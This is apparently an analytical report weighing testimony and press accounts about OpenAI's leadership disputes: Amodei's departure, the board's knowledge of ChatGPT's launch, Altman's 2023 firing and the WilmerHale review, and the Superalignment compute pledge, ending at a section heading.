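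By June 2026 he was more direct. Business Today (2026) reports that he told Bloomberg there was no point in arguing with someone when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". Earlier that year, during a dispute over military contracts, he had called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to colleagues and described a "pattern of behavior" he had often seen from Altman.

Amodei now has a commercial reason to stress trust and safety. Hagey reports that people inside Anthropic describe its brand as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and Anthropic's co-founders hold stakes worth about $200 billion, according to Fortune. People at OpenAI have an incentive to attribute the split to Amodei's ambition. Still, if the reports of his notes are accurate, his distrust began before he became a competitor.

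### Which explanations conflict

Most of the explanations are compatible. Hao writes that Amodei took Altman's behaviour more seriously because he believed it could endanger humanity. If so, his concern about safety made him less willing to tolerate conduct other executives might have accepted, and also gave him a reason to want control of research. His demand to report to the board is poor evidence of whether he wanted safety or power, because either motive could explain it.

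Some accounts of the departures conflict with the evidence. Amodei's work on GPT-3 and his memo contradict the claim that he left because he opposed selling AI at all. A purely personal feud with Brockman does not easily explain why about a dozen others left too, although they may have been loyal to Amodei or attracted by a share in a new company. OpenAI's December 2020 description of a friendly parting is hard to reconcile with the shouting match earlier that year.

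It is unknown whether Altman could have kept Amodei just by giving him more authority, or would also have had to change how OpenAI handled safety. Messages about their last talks might show whether Amodei asked for commitments on safety and whether he would have stayed without them.

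## Whether the board was told about ChatGPT before its launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, an outside director at the time, says she found out about it on Twitter. OpenAI's later leaders have mostly replied that the launch seemed minor, which may be true but does not contradict her account.

The complaint that nobody told the board could mean that Altman gave the outside directors no notice of the launch, that they did not know OpenAI had a chatbot at all, or that he hid it from them on purpose. There is good evidence for the first claim, much less for the second, and very little for the third.

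### Toner's two accounts

Toner made the claim in May 2024 in an interview on the podcast The TED AI Show. Explaining why she and three other directors had fired Altman, she said he had withheld information from them and gave the launch as her first example. "The board was not informed in advance about that," she said. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter."

Two years later, on 6 May 2026, the jury in Musk v. Altman watched a video of Toner's sworn deposition. According to courtroom notes by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), she said she had seen screenshots of ChatGPT on Twitter and was not surprised that nobody had told her, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman was "not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

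Reporters differ on whether Toner was speaking only for herself. Robertson and colleagues describe what Toner saw, whereas Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports her testifying that the nonprofit's board learned of the launch on social media. The difference matters because Toner can know how the other board members found out only from what they told her.

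Business Insider gave a different account of the same deposition. In a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, it wrote that Toner first heard of the release when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. Both accounts can be true if the employee asked after the launch, when screenshots were already circulating, and the other director then mentioned it to Toner. But if the employee asked before 30 November, at least one other director had some warning, and Toner may have had it too. The reporter may also have combined Toner's answers about two different incidents. The full deposition may give the date of the question and the name of the director.

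### Who was on the board

Toner's complaint only makes sense if "the board" means the directors from outside OpenAI. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors, but they helped run the company and almost certainly knew about the launch. Her use of the term is reasonable, since the outside directors were there to supervise the executives.

The board had at least four outside directors when ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. Toner had joined in 2021, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), and she served with McCauley, D'Angelo and Zilis. Fortune (2026) reports that Zilis was a director from 2020 to 2023. Altman's testimony, in notes by Lopatto and Field (2026), also puts her resignation after ChatGPT's release. With Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, the board therefore had at least seven members, one more than when it fired Altman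 a year later. American charities must list their directors in their tax returns, so OpenAI's return for 2022 should name anyone else who served that year. The board's minutes would show who was still a director on the day of the launch.

If the outside directors heard nothing, then Brockman and Sutskever did not tell them either. Brockman was chairman of the board until the firing (Fortune, 2023). If he already held that post in November 2022, he arguably had as much duty as Altman to inform the others. Toner nonetheless directed her complaint at Altman.

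### What the other outside directors have said

Zilis gave Toner's account its strongest support. Musk's lawyers called her to testify in person on the day the jury watched Toner's deposition. She said the "entire board had voiced extreme concern", Robertson and colleagues report. She was troubled by "that whole massive thing happening without any semblance of board communication". This was the first concern about Altman that she raised inside the company. Altman was on the board, so she cannot have meant "entire board" literally, but her words suggest that Toner was not the only outsider who objected.

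Zilis was almost certainly describing an objection the board made after ChatGPT's launch, though a Reuters report can give the impression that the directors knew about the launch beforehand. The report, carried by The Standard as *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*, places her remarks in the period when OpenAI was preparing the release and describes the board's concern as one about releasing ChatGPT. But Zilis was complaining that nobody had communicated with the board, and she called the launch "massive", which it became only later.

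Zilis's ties to Musk are a reason for caution, and OpenAI's lawyers also attacked her memory. According to California Insider (2026), they went through her old messages and pointed out contradictions. When Zilis said that reviewing documents had helped her recall some messages she had forgotten in her deposition, Sarah Eddy replied, "Your long-lost memories have since been recovered." But Zilis does not seem to have held a grudge against Altman. After the board fired him in 2023, she texted him that she cared about him "as a person first and foremost". An email from December 2022 in which she or another director complained about the launch would make her account much harder to doubt.

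The jury watched McCauley's deposition the next day. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a news report on the testimony, Altman failed to inform the board of the decision to launch ChatGPT publicly. This is the reporter's paraphrase, so it does not show exactly what McCauley said she knew. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) uses very similar wording and probably summarizes that report rather than confirming it independently. The news report does quote McCauley as saying that the directors could not trust that the information they received allowed them "to make decisions in an informed way".

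D'Angelo would be an especially useful witness because he voted to remove Altman but stayed on the board afterwards, so he has worked with both sides. Toner told the podcast that all four directors who fired Altman, including D'Angelo, had stopped believing what Altman told them, but she did not say how each of them had learned of ChatGPT.

The three women's accounts are not fully independent. Toner and McCauley both voted to fire Altman and later co-wrote an article defending the decision. All three testified after Toner's interview had made the Twitter story famous, which may have affected what McCauley and Zilis remembered. In one respect, Zilis's support is stronger evidence than McCauley's, because Zilis had left the board before the firing and has no vote to defend.

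### The replies from OpenAI and Altman

The podcast's host sent Altman a transcript of the interview and invited him to respond, but Bret Taylor, the new chairman, replied instead. "We are disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues," he wrote. He said a review by the law firm WilmerHale had found that the firing was not based on worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. He added that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return.

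This statement doesn't cover what the directors knew in November 2022. WilmerHale's finding was about why they fired Altman a year later. Taylor's list also omits statements to the directors themselves, which Toner was complaining about. OpenAI had her exact words and could have denied them. When PYMNTS, a business news site, asked for comment, OpenAI pointed to a statement it had already provided.

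Taylor addressed the launch more directly that week in an Economist article written with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary who had joined the board with him. They were responding to an article by Toner and McCauley in the same magazine. According to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024), Toner and McCauley had stood by the firing and argued that later events were a bad sign for OpenAI's ability to govern itself.

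Taylor and Summers wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a "research project" to learn how useful its models were in conversation. They added that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, had "already been available for more than eight months". That is about right, since developers had been able to use the model since March 2022. Taylor and Summers were explaining why the launch might not have seemed worth mentioning to the board, but they did not write that anyone had mentioned it.

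Taylor and Summers also wrote that they "do not accept" Toner and McCauley's claims about events at OpenAI. The rejection is broad, but it appears to refer to the women's article, and Taylor and Summers discussed ChatGPT separately. Neither man was on the board in 2022, so they could know what happened then only from documents and other people. They praised Altman as "highly forthcoming" in the six months they had worked with him, but that is evidence of how he treated a different board after he had nearly lost his job.

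In a January 2025 interview, Bloomberg asked Altman what the old board had meant by saying he was not consistently candid. Altman brought up the story that he had not told the board about ChatGPT and said, "I have a different memory and interpretation of that." He added that he certainly had not been saying, "We're gonna launch this thing that is gonna be a huge deal." The blogger thezvi quotes the interview at length in *OpenAI #10*.

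This is the closest any of these replies comes to a denial. Altman did not say that he had told the outside directors, or give any details of when or how. He may remember mentioning a chatbot in passing, without presenting it as a major launch, and the directors may not have noticed or remembered. In the same interview he complained of "an unfair characterization" of how he told the board about the launch. This implies that he did tell the board, but the words about telling it are in square brackets in the quotation, so an editor probably added them.

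Altman's explanation to the directors just after the launch would be better evidence than his recollection two years later. Toner said in her interview that he could always give an "innocuous sounding explanation" for any single incident. If the directors complained about ChatGPT, as Zilis testified, he presumably had to explain himself at the time. An email apologising for not telling them would largely confirm their account, while one reminding them of an earlier conversation would support his.

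At the trial, Altman said he felt "badly for the misunderstandings" with the board, according to Lopatto and Field. The full transcript would show whether any lawyer asked him about the launch and, if so, whether he repeated under oath that he remembered it differently.

### Whether the launch was worth reporting

ChatGPT's launch was quiet. According to South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*, OpenAI described ChatGPT simply as a model that "interacts in a conversational way", and it became a hit over the following days and weeks. The Atlantic reported that people inside the company had called it a "low-key research preview". It would be unfair to judge Altman's silence by ChatGPT's later success, since few people would now ask whether he had told the directors if the public had lost interest within a week.

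The age of the underlying model matters less than Taylor and Summers suggest. Developers had been using GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, but ChatGPT was a version trained further for conversation, and anyone could use it for free. The release changed who would use the technology and what they might do with it. A board whose job was to put OpenAI's mission before its profits could reasonably have wanted to discuss that, even if nobody expected many users.

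Altman's recollections also make the decision sound less routine. Keegan (2025) reports in *Altman*, citing the Bloomberg interview, that Altman released ChatGPT against his team's advice. He recalled colleagues asking why he was making them launch it and telling him, "It's not ready." If he overruled them, he knew the release was contentious, whether or not he expected it to succeed. But his colleagues may only have thought that the chatbot gave poor answers, which would hardly be a matter for the board. Their messages from November 2022 would show whether they were worried about quality or safety.

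Comparing ChatGPT with other products would be a fairer test than hindsight. OpenAI introduced the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022. If Altman told the outside directors about DALL-E 2 in advance but not about ChatGPT, his silence about ChatGPT is hard to explain. If he told them about neither, he habitually left them out. Toner's remark that she was used to the board not being well informed suggests a habit, which would be worse for the board's oversight than a single omission but would make it less likely that he singled out ChatGPT.

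### No notice, no knowledge or concealment

The claim that the outside directors received no formal notice is well supported. Toner and Zilis made it under oath, and McCauley apparently did too. OpenAI had an obvious reason to contradict them, but when Taylor and Summers answered Toner, they didn't cite any email or board paper announcing the launch, even though WilmerHale had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including Toner and McCauley. Their silence on this point isn't proof, because OpenAI may have preferred to keep such papers private. A message about the launch from Altman to the outside directors, sent before it happened, would disprove the claim.

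It is less certain that the directors were unaware of a chat product. They could have known that OpenAI was working on a chatbot without knowing its name or launch date, although Toner's sentence about Twitter gives the impression that they had never heard of it. That would be consistent with the report of McCauley's testimony, which mentions only the decision to launch, and with Zilis's complaint, which was about communication. It would also help explain why Altman remembers events differently. Slides from the 2022 board meetings and the directors' own messages are the most likely to show what they had seen.

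To show that Altman deliberately concealed the launch, his critics would need evidence that he considered telling the outside directors and chose not to. Toner concluded under oath that Altman was not motivated to help the board do its job, which suggests indifference more than a plan. Altman told Bloomberg that he did not think he had been "sneaky", though he conceded that, because he was moving so fast, "the board did not understand the full picture". Deliberate concealment also seems unlikely because Sutskever was on the board and could have told the other directors at any time.

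Altman had possible reasons not to tell the board. His staff were already objecting, and the outside directors might have objected too. He may also have been wary of Zilis. He testified that keeping her on the board in 2022 had been a "close call" because Musk was playing a larger part in her life than she had first indicated. When OpenAI's lawyers asked whether her job had included passing information to Musk, she answered, "Certainly not." Distrust of Zilis might explain why Altman did not tell her about an unreleased product, but not why he left out Toner and McCauley. None of this shows that he acted on such motives. A message from November 2022 in which he or an aide discussed whether to tell the board would be much stronger evidence of his intent.

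## Why the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's board (Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner) dismissed Altman as chief executive. In a statement published that day (OpenAI, 2023), they announced that "a deliberative review process" had led them to conclude that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but they gave no example.

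A memo the directors read before the vote and their later testimony show fairly well what they believed. It is harder to establish whether they were right, because much of the evidence came from one executive, Murati, and Altman has mostly answered it in general terms.

### From the firing to the return

Altman testified in May 2026 that the directors told him he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain further. According to Lopatto and Field, he warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos. They replied that it was too late to stop it.

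The directors also removed Brockman as chairman. They expected him to keep his job at the company, but he quit in protest. Fortune (2023) reported that Murati, whom the directors had chosen as interim chief executive, moved to rehire Altman. The directors then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch.

Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned, as Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*. Microsoft made plans to hire Altman and other OpenAI staff. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman and Brockman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats, and D'Angelo stayed with two new directors, Taylor and Summers.

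The reversal is poor evidence that the directors' original reason was false. Sutskever signed the letter calling for Altman's return, but he told the jury he did so to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He could have believed both that Altman was dishonest and that OpenAI would not survive without him.

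### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year but had not planned it, because it "didn't seem feasible". He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession for unrelated reasons, and the three remaining outside directors were people he thought might listen.

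Toner's account fits Sutskever's. Ortutay and O'Brien report that she testified the decision began when Sutskever contacted her to confide his concerns. After Sutskever talked to the outside directors, one of them asked whether he had screenshots to support what he was telling them. He thought it was most likely D'Angelo who asked.

Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo about Altman. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent the memo only to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, in an email that disappears after reading, because he feared a leak. He left Altman out of the discussions because he thought Altman would "find a way to make them disappear". He testified that he had thought it appropriate to fire Altman.

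Reporters disagree about how long Sutskever spent collecting evidence for the board. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes a year of work, while Wang reports that it took months. In the deposition, the year refers to how long he had been considering Altman's removal, and the directors asked for screenshots only near the end of it. The deposition therefore gives less support to the idea of a year-long secret investigation.

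The memo is the best document on the firing, because it shows what three of the four directors had received before they voted. It is much weaker evidence that Altman did what Sutskever accused him of. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He had not spoken to several of the people whose conversations or opinions he described, because "it didn't occur to me". His account of Altman's departure from Y Combinator came from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive.

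He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain colleagues, including Bob McGrew, a senior research manager. He did not know whether they had, and he did not recall discussing it with the directors. When OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy pressed him on one of the accusations, he denied that new facts had changed his view but said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

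Sutskever did have first-hand knowledge of one episode. He wrote that Altman had lied to him and pitted him against Jakub Pachocki, who later succeeded him as chief scientist. In the deposition, he said Altman had told the two men conflicting things about how the company would be run. Altman may have deceived one of them, or he may have changed his mind between conversations. Sutskever also had a personal stake, since the quarrel concerned his own authority. Pachocki's recollection or Altman's messages to each man would help show whether Altman lied or changed his mind.

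Sutskever also sent the directors a critical memo about Brockman. Sutskever's lawyers have a copy, and Musk's lawyers complained at the end of the deposition that they had not received it. The memo might explain why the directors removed Brockman as chairman but wanted him to stay at the company.

The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation drew on Sutskever's memos and Amodei's notes. According to Semafor, Farrow and Marantz wrote that some directors took such documents as proof that Altman "could not be trusted" with the future of humanity, which is further evidence of what the directors believed. The article also went well beyond the firing. The podcast interview *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) covers possible fraud, OpenAI's safety work, the old proposal to sell AGI to governments, and Altman's dealings in the Gulf. The reasons Toner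 gave under oath for the firing did not include the Gulf dealings or the sales proposal.

### Murati's part

Toner testified that two members of Altman's "inner management team" had raised concerns with the board about his management, according to the Business Insider report on Slashdot. She almost certainly meant Sutskever and Murati. Fortune (2024) cites a New York Times report that the board based its case partly on Murati's criticism. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* describes memos questioning Altman's management that she sent to both him and the board. Sutskever's memo included screenshots of her written review of Altman and a section on his alleged retaliation for it.

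In her deposition, which the jury watched on video, Murati said she was concerned that Altman told one person one thing and another person "a completely different thing". She also said he struggled to make decisions on "big controversial things". Bloomberg's report on the trial says she complained that Musk created chaos among executives, but this is probably a slip, because Business Insider quotes her as saying "Sam creating chaos" and she joined the leadership team only around the time Musk left.

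Murati's view of the firing itself is less clear. Reuters reports that Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". He thought it "possible and likely" that he had shown her the finished memo, but he did not definitely remember doing so. She accepted Altman's job when the directors offered it, then tried to bring him back.

Murati was also in touch with Altman while she held his job. When he texted to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad." One short reply is weak evidence of whose side she was on. Hayden Field wrote in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Murati's records "mostly confuse her own story".

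Murati testified that she supported Altman's return because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". This plausibly explains her conduct after the firing, and Sutskever gave nearly the same reason for his, but it does not establish what she wanted beforehand. She may have hoped the directors would restrain Altman and been alarmed when they dismissed him, or she may have supported his dismissal until she saw the staff's reaction. Sutskever's testimony shows that they discussed the dismissal, but not that she agreed to it. The messages she sent him with the screenshots are the most likely source for what she thought he would do with them.

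The documents and testimony therefore suggest that Sutskever started the process and that Murati was his main source. The current evidence doesn't support describing her as the organiser of the firing.

### The safety review of a new model

Murati's most specific accusation concerned OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed new models before their release. She testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need this review, and that his statement was false. Peters reported her testimony in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, which says that Jason Kwon headed the legal department at the time and that the New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the firing.

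Murati now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, but Sutskever's memo shows that she was already making the accusation in 2023, when she was still one of Altman's most senior colleagues. The memo contained a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the initials of the safety board), and she had supplied its screenshots. The memo is not independent support for her account, however, because Sutskever got the story only from her.

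In his deposition he could not say whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He also admitted that he knew only second-hand whether Altman was for or against a review, and he had not asked Kwon.

Eddy's questions suggested two defenses of Altman. She asked Sutskever whether he knew that Kwon had in fact been disturbed by his conversations with Altman, and whether he was sure that Kwon had been general counsel at the time. If another lawyer had told Altman that no review was necessary, Altman's statement about the legal department could have been true even if Kwon disagreed. Altman could also have misunderstood Kwon. The best evidence of whether Altman misreported Kwon's opinion would be Kwon's own testimony, or a message in which Kwon gave Altman that opinion.

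For now the accusation rests on one witness, supported by screenshots that she chose. It also fits the board's stated reason only indirectly, because the directors accused Altman of a lack of candour with them, and he allegedly said this to an employee. They could reasonably have thought that a chief executive who misled his deputy about safety would mislead them too, but that is an inference.

Toner accused Altman more directly in her May 2024 podcast interview, saying that he had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes "on multiple occasions". Testing this would require comparing what he told the directors, in board papers or minutes, with the safety board's records of which models it had reviewed.

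### The OpenAI Startup Fund

Toner also complained that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which launched in 2021 and invested in young companies that used AI. According to NDTV, Altman owned the fund, raised its money from outside investors and made its investment decisions. OpenAI marketed it as something like a corporate venture fund, which is normally an arm of the company it is named after.

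Sources other than Toner confirm that Altman owned the fund. In a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 29 March 2024, OpenAI replaced him with Ian Hathaway, a partner in the fund since its launch. In a statement quoted by Quartz, OpenAI said that the original structure had been "a temporary arrangement" and had involved "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam".

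At the trial, Altman said he had never received any money from the fund and had temporarily been its general partner, the person legally in charge of it. He was the only senior executive without OpenAI equity, and he said that giving the position to anyone else on the team would have had "adverse tax consequences".

The fund's accounts and tax returns could confirm this. If it is right, it answers the suspicion that Altman set up the fund to enrich himself. But Toner's complaint was that he hadn't told the directors about his position, which could be true even if his reason for holding it was innocent. OpenAI began its statement with "As previously communicated" but did not say whom it had told about the arrangement or when.

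According to Rude Vulture, a witness at the trial testified that the directors discovered during an exchange that "Sam was the owner of the fund". Rude Vulture does not identify the witness in that passage. The quotation supports Toner's account if it comes from another director, but it is not independent evidence if it comes from Toner herself. A written record of the exchange, if one survives, would show whether Altman volunteered the information or gave it only when the directors asked.

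Toner joined the board in 2021, the year the fund began. Altman could have explained the fund's structure to the directors before she arrived, and she would then sincerely remember never hearing about it. The board's minutes from that year should show whether he did. Documents support the claim that Altman owned the fund, but the claim that he failed to disclose this relies on the word of Toner and perhaps one other witness.

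Some of the other complaints about Altman's investments are less relevant to his candour. Zilis testified that a possible deal with the fusion company Helion seemed to come "out of left field", but Altman and Brockman had told the board that they had invested in Helion. She was questioning whether OpenAI should bet on an unproven technology.

### The attempt to remove Toner

In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. In her podcast interview she said that the paper angered Altman and that he then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Fortune (2024) reported that, by her account, this brought the conflict to a crisis.

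Sutskever confirmed part of the story in his deposition. He said he had discussed with Altman whether Toner should be asked to leave, although he could not remember the details, and that he had supported the idea himself at one point. He thought that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. About a month later, he voted with Toner to fire Altman.

Toner's accusation depends on what Altman told the other directors, since trying to remove a director is not dishonest in itself. The Ringer (2026) reports that at the trial she described his "habit of putting words in other people's mouths", which suggests that he misreported one director's opinion to another. Each director he spoke to is a potential witness to this. Their messages from October 2023 could be especially valuable because such a misreport, unlike the safety review, would be a direct example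 of what the board accused him of.

### Altman's defence

Altman answered the accusations in court on 12 May 2026. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, and called what had gone wrong "misunderstandings", Wang reports. He called the firing an "incredible betrayal". According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), when Musk's lawyer Steven Molo cross-examined him, Altman refused to concede that the directors had fired him for lying and insisted the causes were miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

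Altman denies that he intended to deceive the directors. His denial can be true even if some of what he told them was wrong or incomplete, as he came close to admitting in a Bloomberg interview in January 2025. The directors did not have to prove intent to lose confidence in him, because a board needs accurate information and carelessness can deprive it of that as effectively as lying.

Molo reminded Altman that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had testified that he lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it. When Molo raised McCauley's accusation that Altman had created "a toxic culture of lying", Altman said he had not heard her testimony, Futurism reports.

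Those answers were unhelpful, but so were many of the questions. Lopatto and Field report that Molo spent more than ten minutes on people who had called Altman dishonest, including the Amodeis and the New Yorker's reporters, until Gonzalez Rogers wanted him to move on. Altman gave a specific answer about the fund when his own lawyer questioned him, but the reports of his testimony contain no equally specific answer about the safety review.

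### Whether safety was the motive

Because the board gave so little detail, outsiders came up with their own explanations. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who worry about dangerous AI. Toner had ties to the movement. On this theory, the directors fired Altman because they thought he was developing AI too fast.

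Toner denied that the board fired Altman over AI safety. She told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023, soon after leaving the board, that the reason was a lack of trust, Robison reports. On X she wrote, "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", and said the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company. She gave a consistent account in sworn testimony in 2026, describing "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, his resistance to oversight and his "manipulation of board processes".

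Murati also testified that her complaint was not about safety. Her testimony carries some weight because the directors relied on her material, but she was not a director and could speak only for herself.

Sutskever's motives seem to have been more mixed. Fortune's 2024 report on the departures from OpenAI describes him as alarmed that Altman was not paying attention to AI's risks. According to Wang, he expressed concern at the trial that Altman's behaviour was not conducive to a safe environment for developing AGI. Yet he wrote about lying and the treatment of executives on the first page of his memo. He seems to have seen Altman's conduct as a danger because of what OpenAI was building.

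That may be true of the other directors too. An airline's directors might dismiss a chief executive for misreporting the results of safety inspections without wanting to fly fewer planes, but safety would still be part of the reason they needed the truth. Similarly, Toner's complaint about inaccurate accounts of OpenAI's safety processes does not contradict her denial that she wanted to slow the work. Nobody has published a document from before the vote in which the directors proposed slowing it.

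Supporters of Khosla's theory can point to what Toner said after the firing. At a meeting, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied that it would be consistent. She largely confirmed this when she told the Wall Street Journal that even the company's collapse might "align with the mission". Her reply is good evidence that she put OpenAI's stated purpose ahead of its survival, as its structure arguably required. But she was responding to pressure to reverse the firing, so her reply is only weak evidence that she had voted for it to slow the company down.

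Sutskever also testified that, over the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended very soon after they began. Sutskever opposed the idea. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, especially Toner.

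If the directors discussed this merger before 17 November, that would strengthen the theory that they wanted a more cautious company in charge. Sutskever said the discussion came afterwards, when OpenAI had lost its chief executive and its staff were threatening to leave. A desperate search for new leadership would explain talks at that point equally well. The first message between Toner and Anthropic about a merger would show when the idea arose and who proposed it.

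### What WilmerHale found

When Altman returned, OpenAI promised an independent review. On 8 December 2023 a committee of two directors, Taylor and Summers, hired WilmerHale. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024.

WilmerHale concluded that the directors' statement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", meaning that they fired Altman because they had lost trust in him. The firm rejected safety as a motive, along with the others that Taylor later listed in his reply to Toner's podcast interview. It found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

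WilmerHale's findings give each side some support. The firm confirmed that the directors believed Altman had not been candid with them, and it found that they did not have to fire him. Neither finding establishes whether he had been candid or had done anything wrong. OpenAI's summary contains no conclusion about any particular statement, including those about the safety review and the Startup Fund. WilmerHale is not known to have decided whether he lied, so the summary is not proof either way.

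WilmerHale did criticise the directors for acting on "an abridged timeframe", without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. This is hard to reconcile with the directors' statement, which described a "deliberative review process" and which the firm accepted as accurate. The directors may have deliberated at length among themselves but investigated very little. In his deposition, Sutskever also called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience.

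Toner said in her podcast interview that the board kept its plan secret because Altman would have done everything in his power to undermine the board if he had learned of it before they acted. This explains why the directors did not warn him. It is a less convincing reason for not checking the memo, since Sutskever had listed colleagues they could speak to, though every conversation would have increased the risk of a leak.

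OpenAI has not published a full report, and it is uncertain whether WilmerHale wrote one. OpenAI's summary mentions only that the firm "briefed" the committee several times. The best sign of a written report is OODA Loop's (2024) statement that the lawyers had "submitted their report". But OODA Loop was describing the announcement from outside, and "report" may refer to a spoken presentation. Lawyers sometimes avoid putting sensitive findings in writing because an opponent might later demand them in court.

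No public document establishes whether a written WilmerHale report exists. WilmerHale's agreement with OpenAI should specify what the firm had to deliver. If OpenAI withheld a report from Musk in the lawsuit as confidential legal advice, the report might also appear on OpenAI's list of withheld documents.

### Who chose the reviewers

The independence of the review depends partly on how Taylor and Summers came to oversee it. Altman testified that one of his main conditions for returning was that the old board leave. He wanted a new one that was "stable" and "would work with me", The Mendocino Voice reports. He therefore influenced who sat on the board that would investigate his dismissal.

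Altman did not choose the new board alone. When he returned, he and Taylor sent messages to staff, in which Altman thanked D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner for "working with us to come to this solution". The new directors were evidently part of a settlement that the old ones accepted. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also played a major part in choosing them. According to Wang, Nadella denied having demanded Altman's reinstatement and said that Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI, but this denial does not cover the selection of directors.

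In his message, Altman named all three members of the new board as overseers of the review, but D'Angelo was not on the committee that hired WilmerHale. Leaving him out was sensible because the firm had to examine his conduct. In March 2024, Taylor announced that the board, which still included D'Angelo, had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. D'Angelo had voted to fire Altman four months earlier. He may have learned something from WilmerHale that changed his mind about Altman's honesty, or he may have decided that OpenAI needed Altman regardless.

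Sutskever, whom WilmerHale interviewed, said in his deposition that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence. He said he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. That November, Altman, Nadella and the departing directors proposed and rejected names in messages that would show whether Altman picked the two men who oversaw the review or merely accepted them.

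## Whether OpenAI kept its promise of 20% of its compute for Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, along with a promise of 20% of the compute the company then had. By late May 2024, both leaders had resigned, OpenAI had dissolved the team, and people familiar with its work had said it never received anything near that amount. OpenAI answered that it had promised the compute to safety work throughout the company and was keeping the promise.

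Both sides could be right, because OpenAI worded the pledge loosely and gave itself until July 2027 to meet it. The team may have had less compute than it needed even though the company had not broken the pledge as written.

### The wording of the pledge

OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment*, an announcement by Leike and Sutskever posted on 5 July 2023. They argued that existing ways of training AI to follow human intentions relied on human supervision, and that people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They planned to build an automated researcher that was roughly as good as a human at working on this problem, and then run it on "vast amounts of compute". They also planned to use AI systems to evaluate other AI systems, and to train misaligned models on purpose to check that their tests would catch them, which also takes a lot of chips.

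Leike and Sutskever stated the pledge twice. In the opening summary, they wrote that OpenAI was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, they repeated the figure of 20% of the compute "secured to date", but added that OpenAI would use it over "the next four years" and that its purpose was to solve the problem of "superintelligence alignment". They called the new team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but wrote that they expected "many teams to contribute".

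The words "secured to date" fix the base at July 2023, so the pledge does not grow when OpenAI buys more chips. But the announcement does not give the size of that base or specify whether it included chips that suppliers had promised but not yet delivered. It sets no schedule within the four years. "This effort" could mean the team or the company's whole attempt to solve the problem. Leike and Sutskever did not say which work would count towards the 20%.

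People soon shortened the pledge in ways that made it sound larger. Leike himself tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post described the compute as what OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which omits "to date" and could be read as including later purchases.

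### What 20% could amount to

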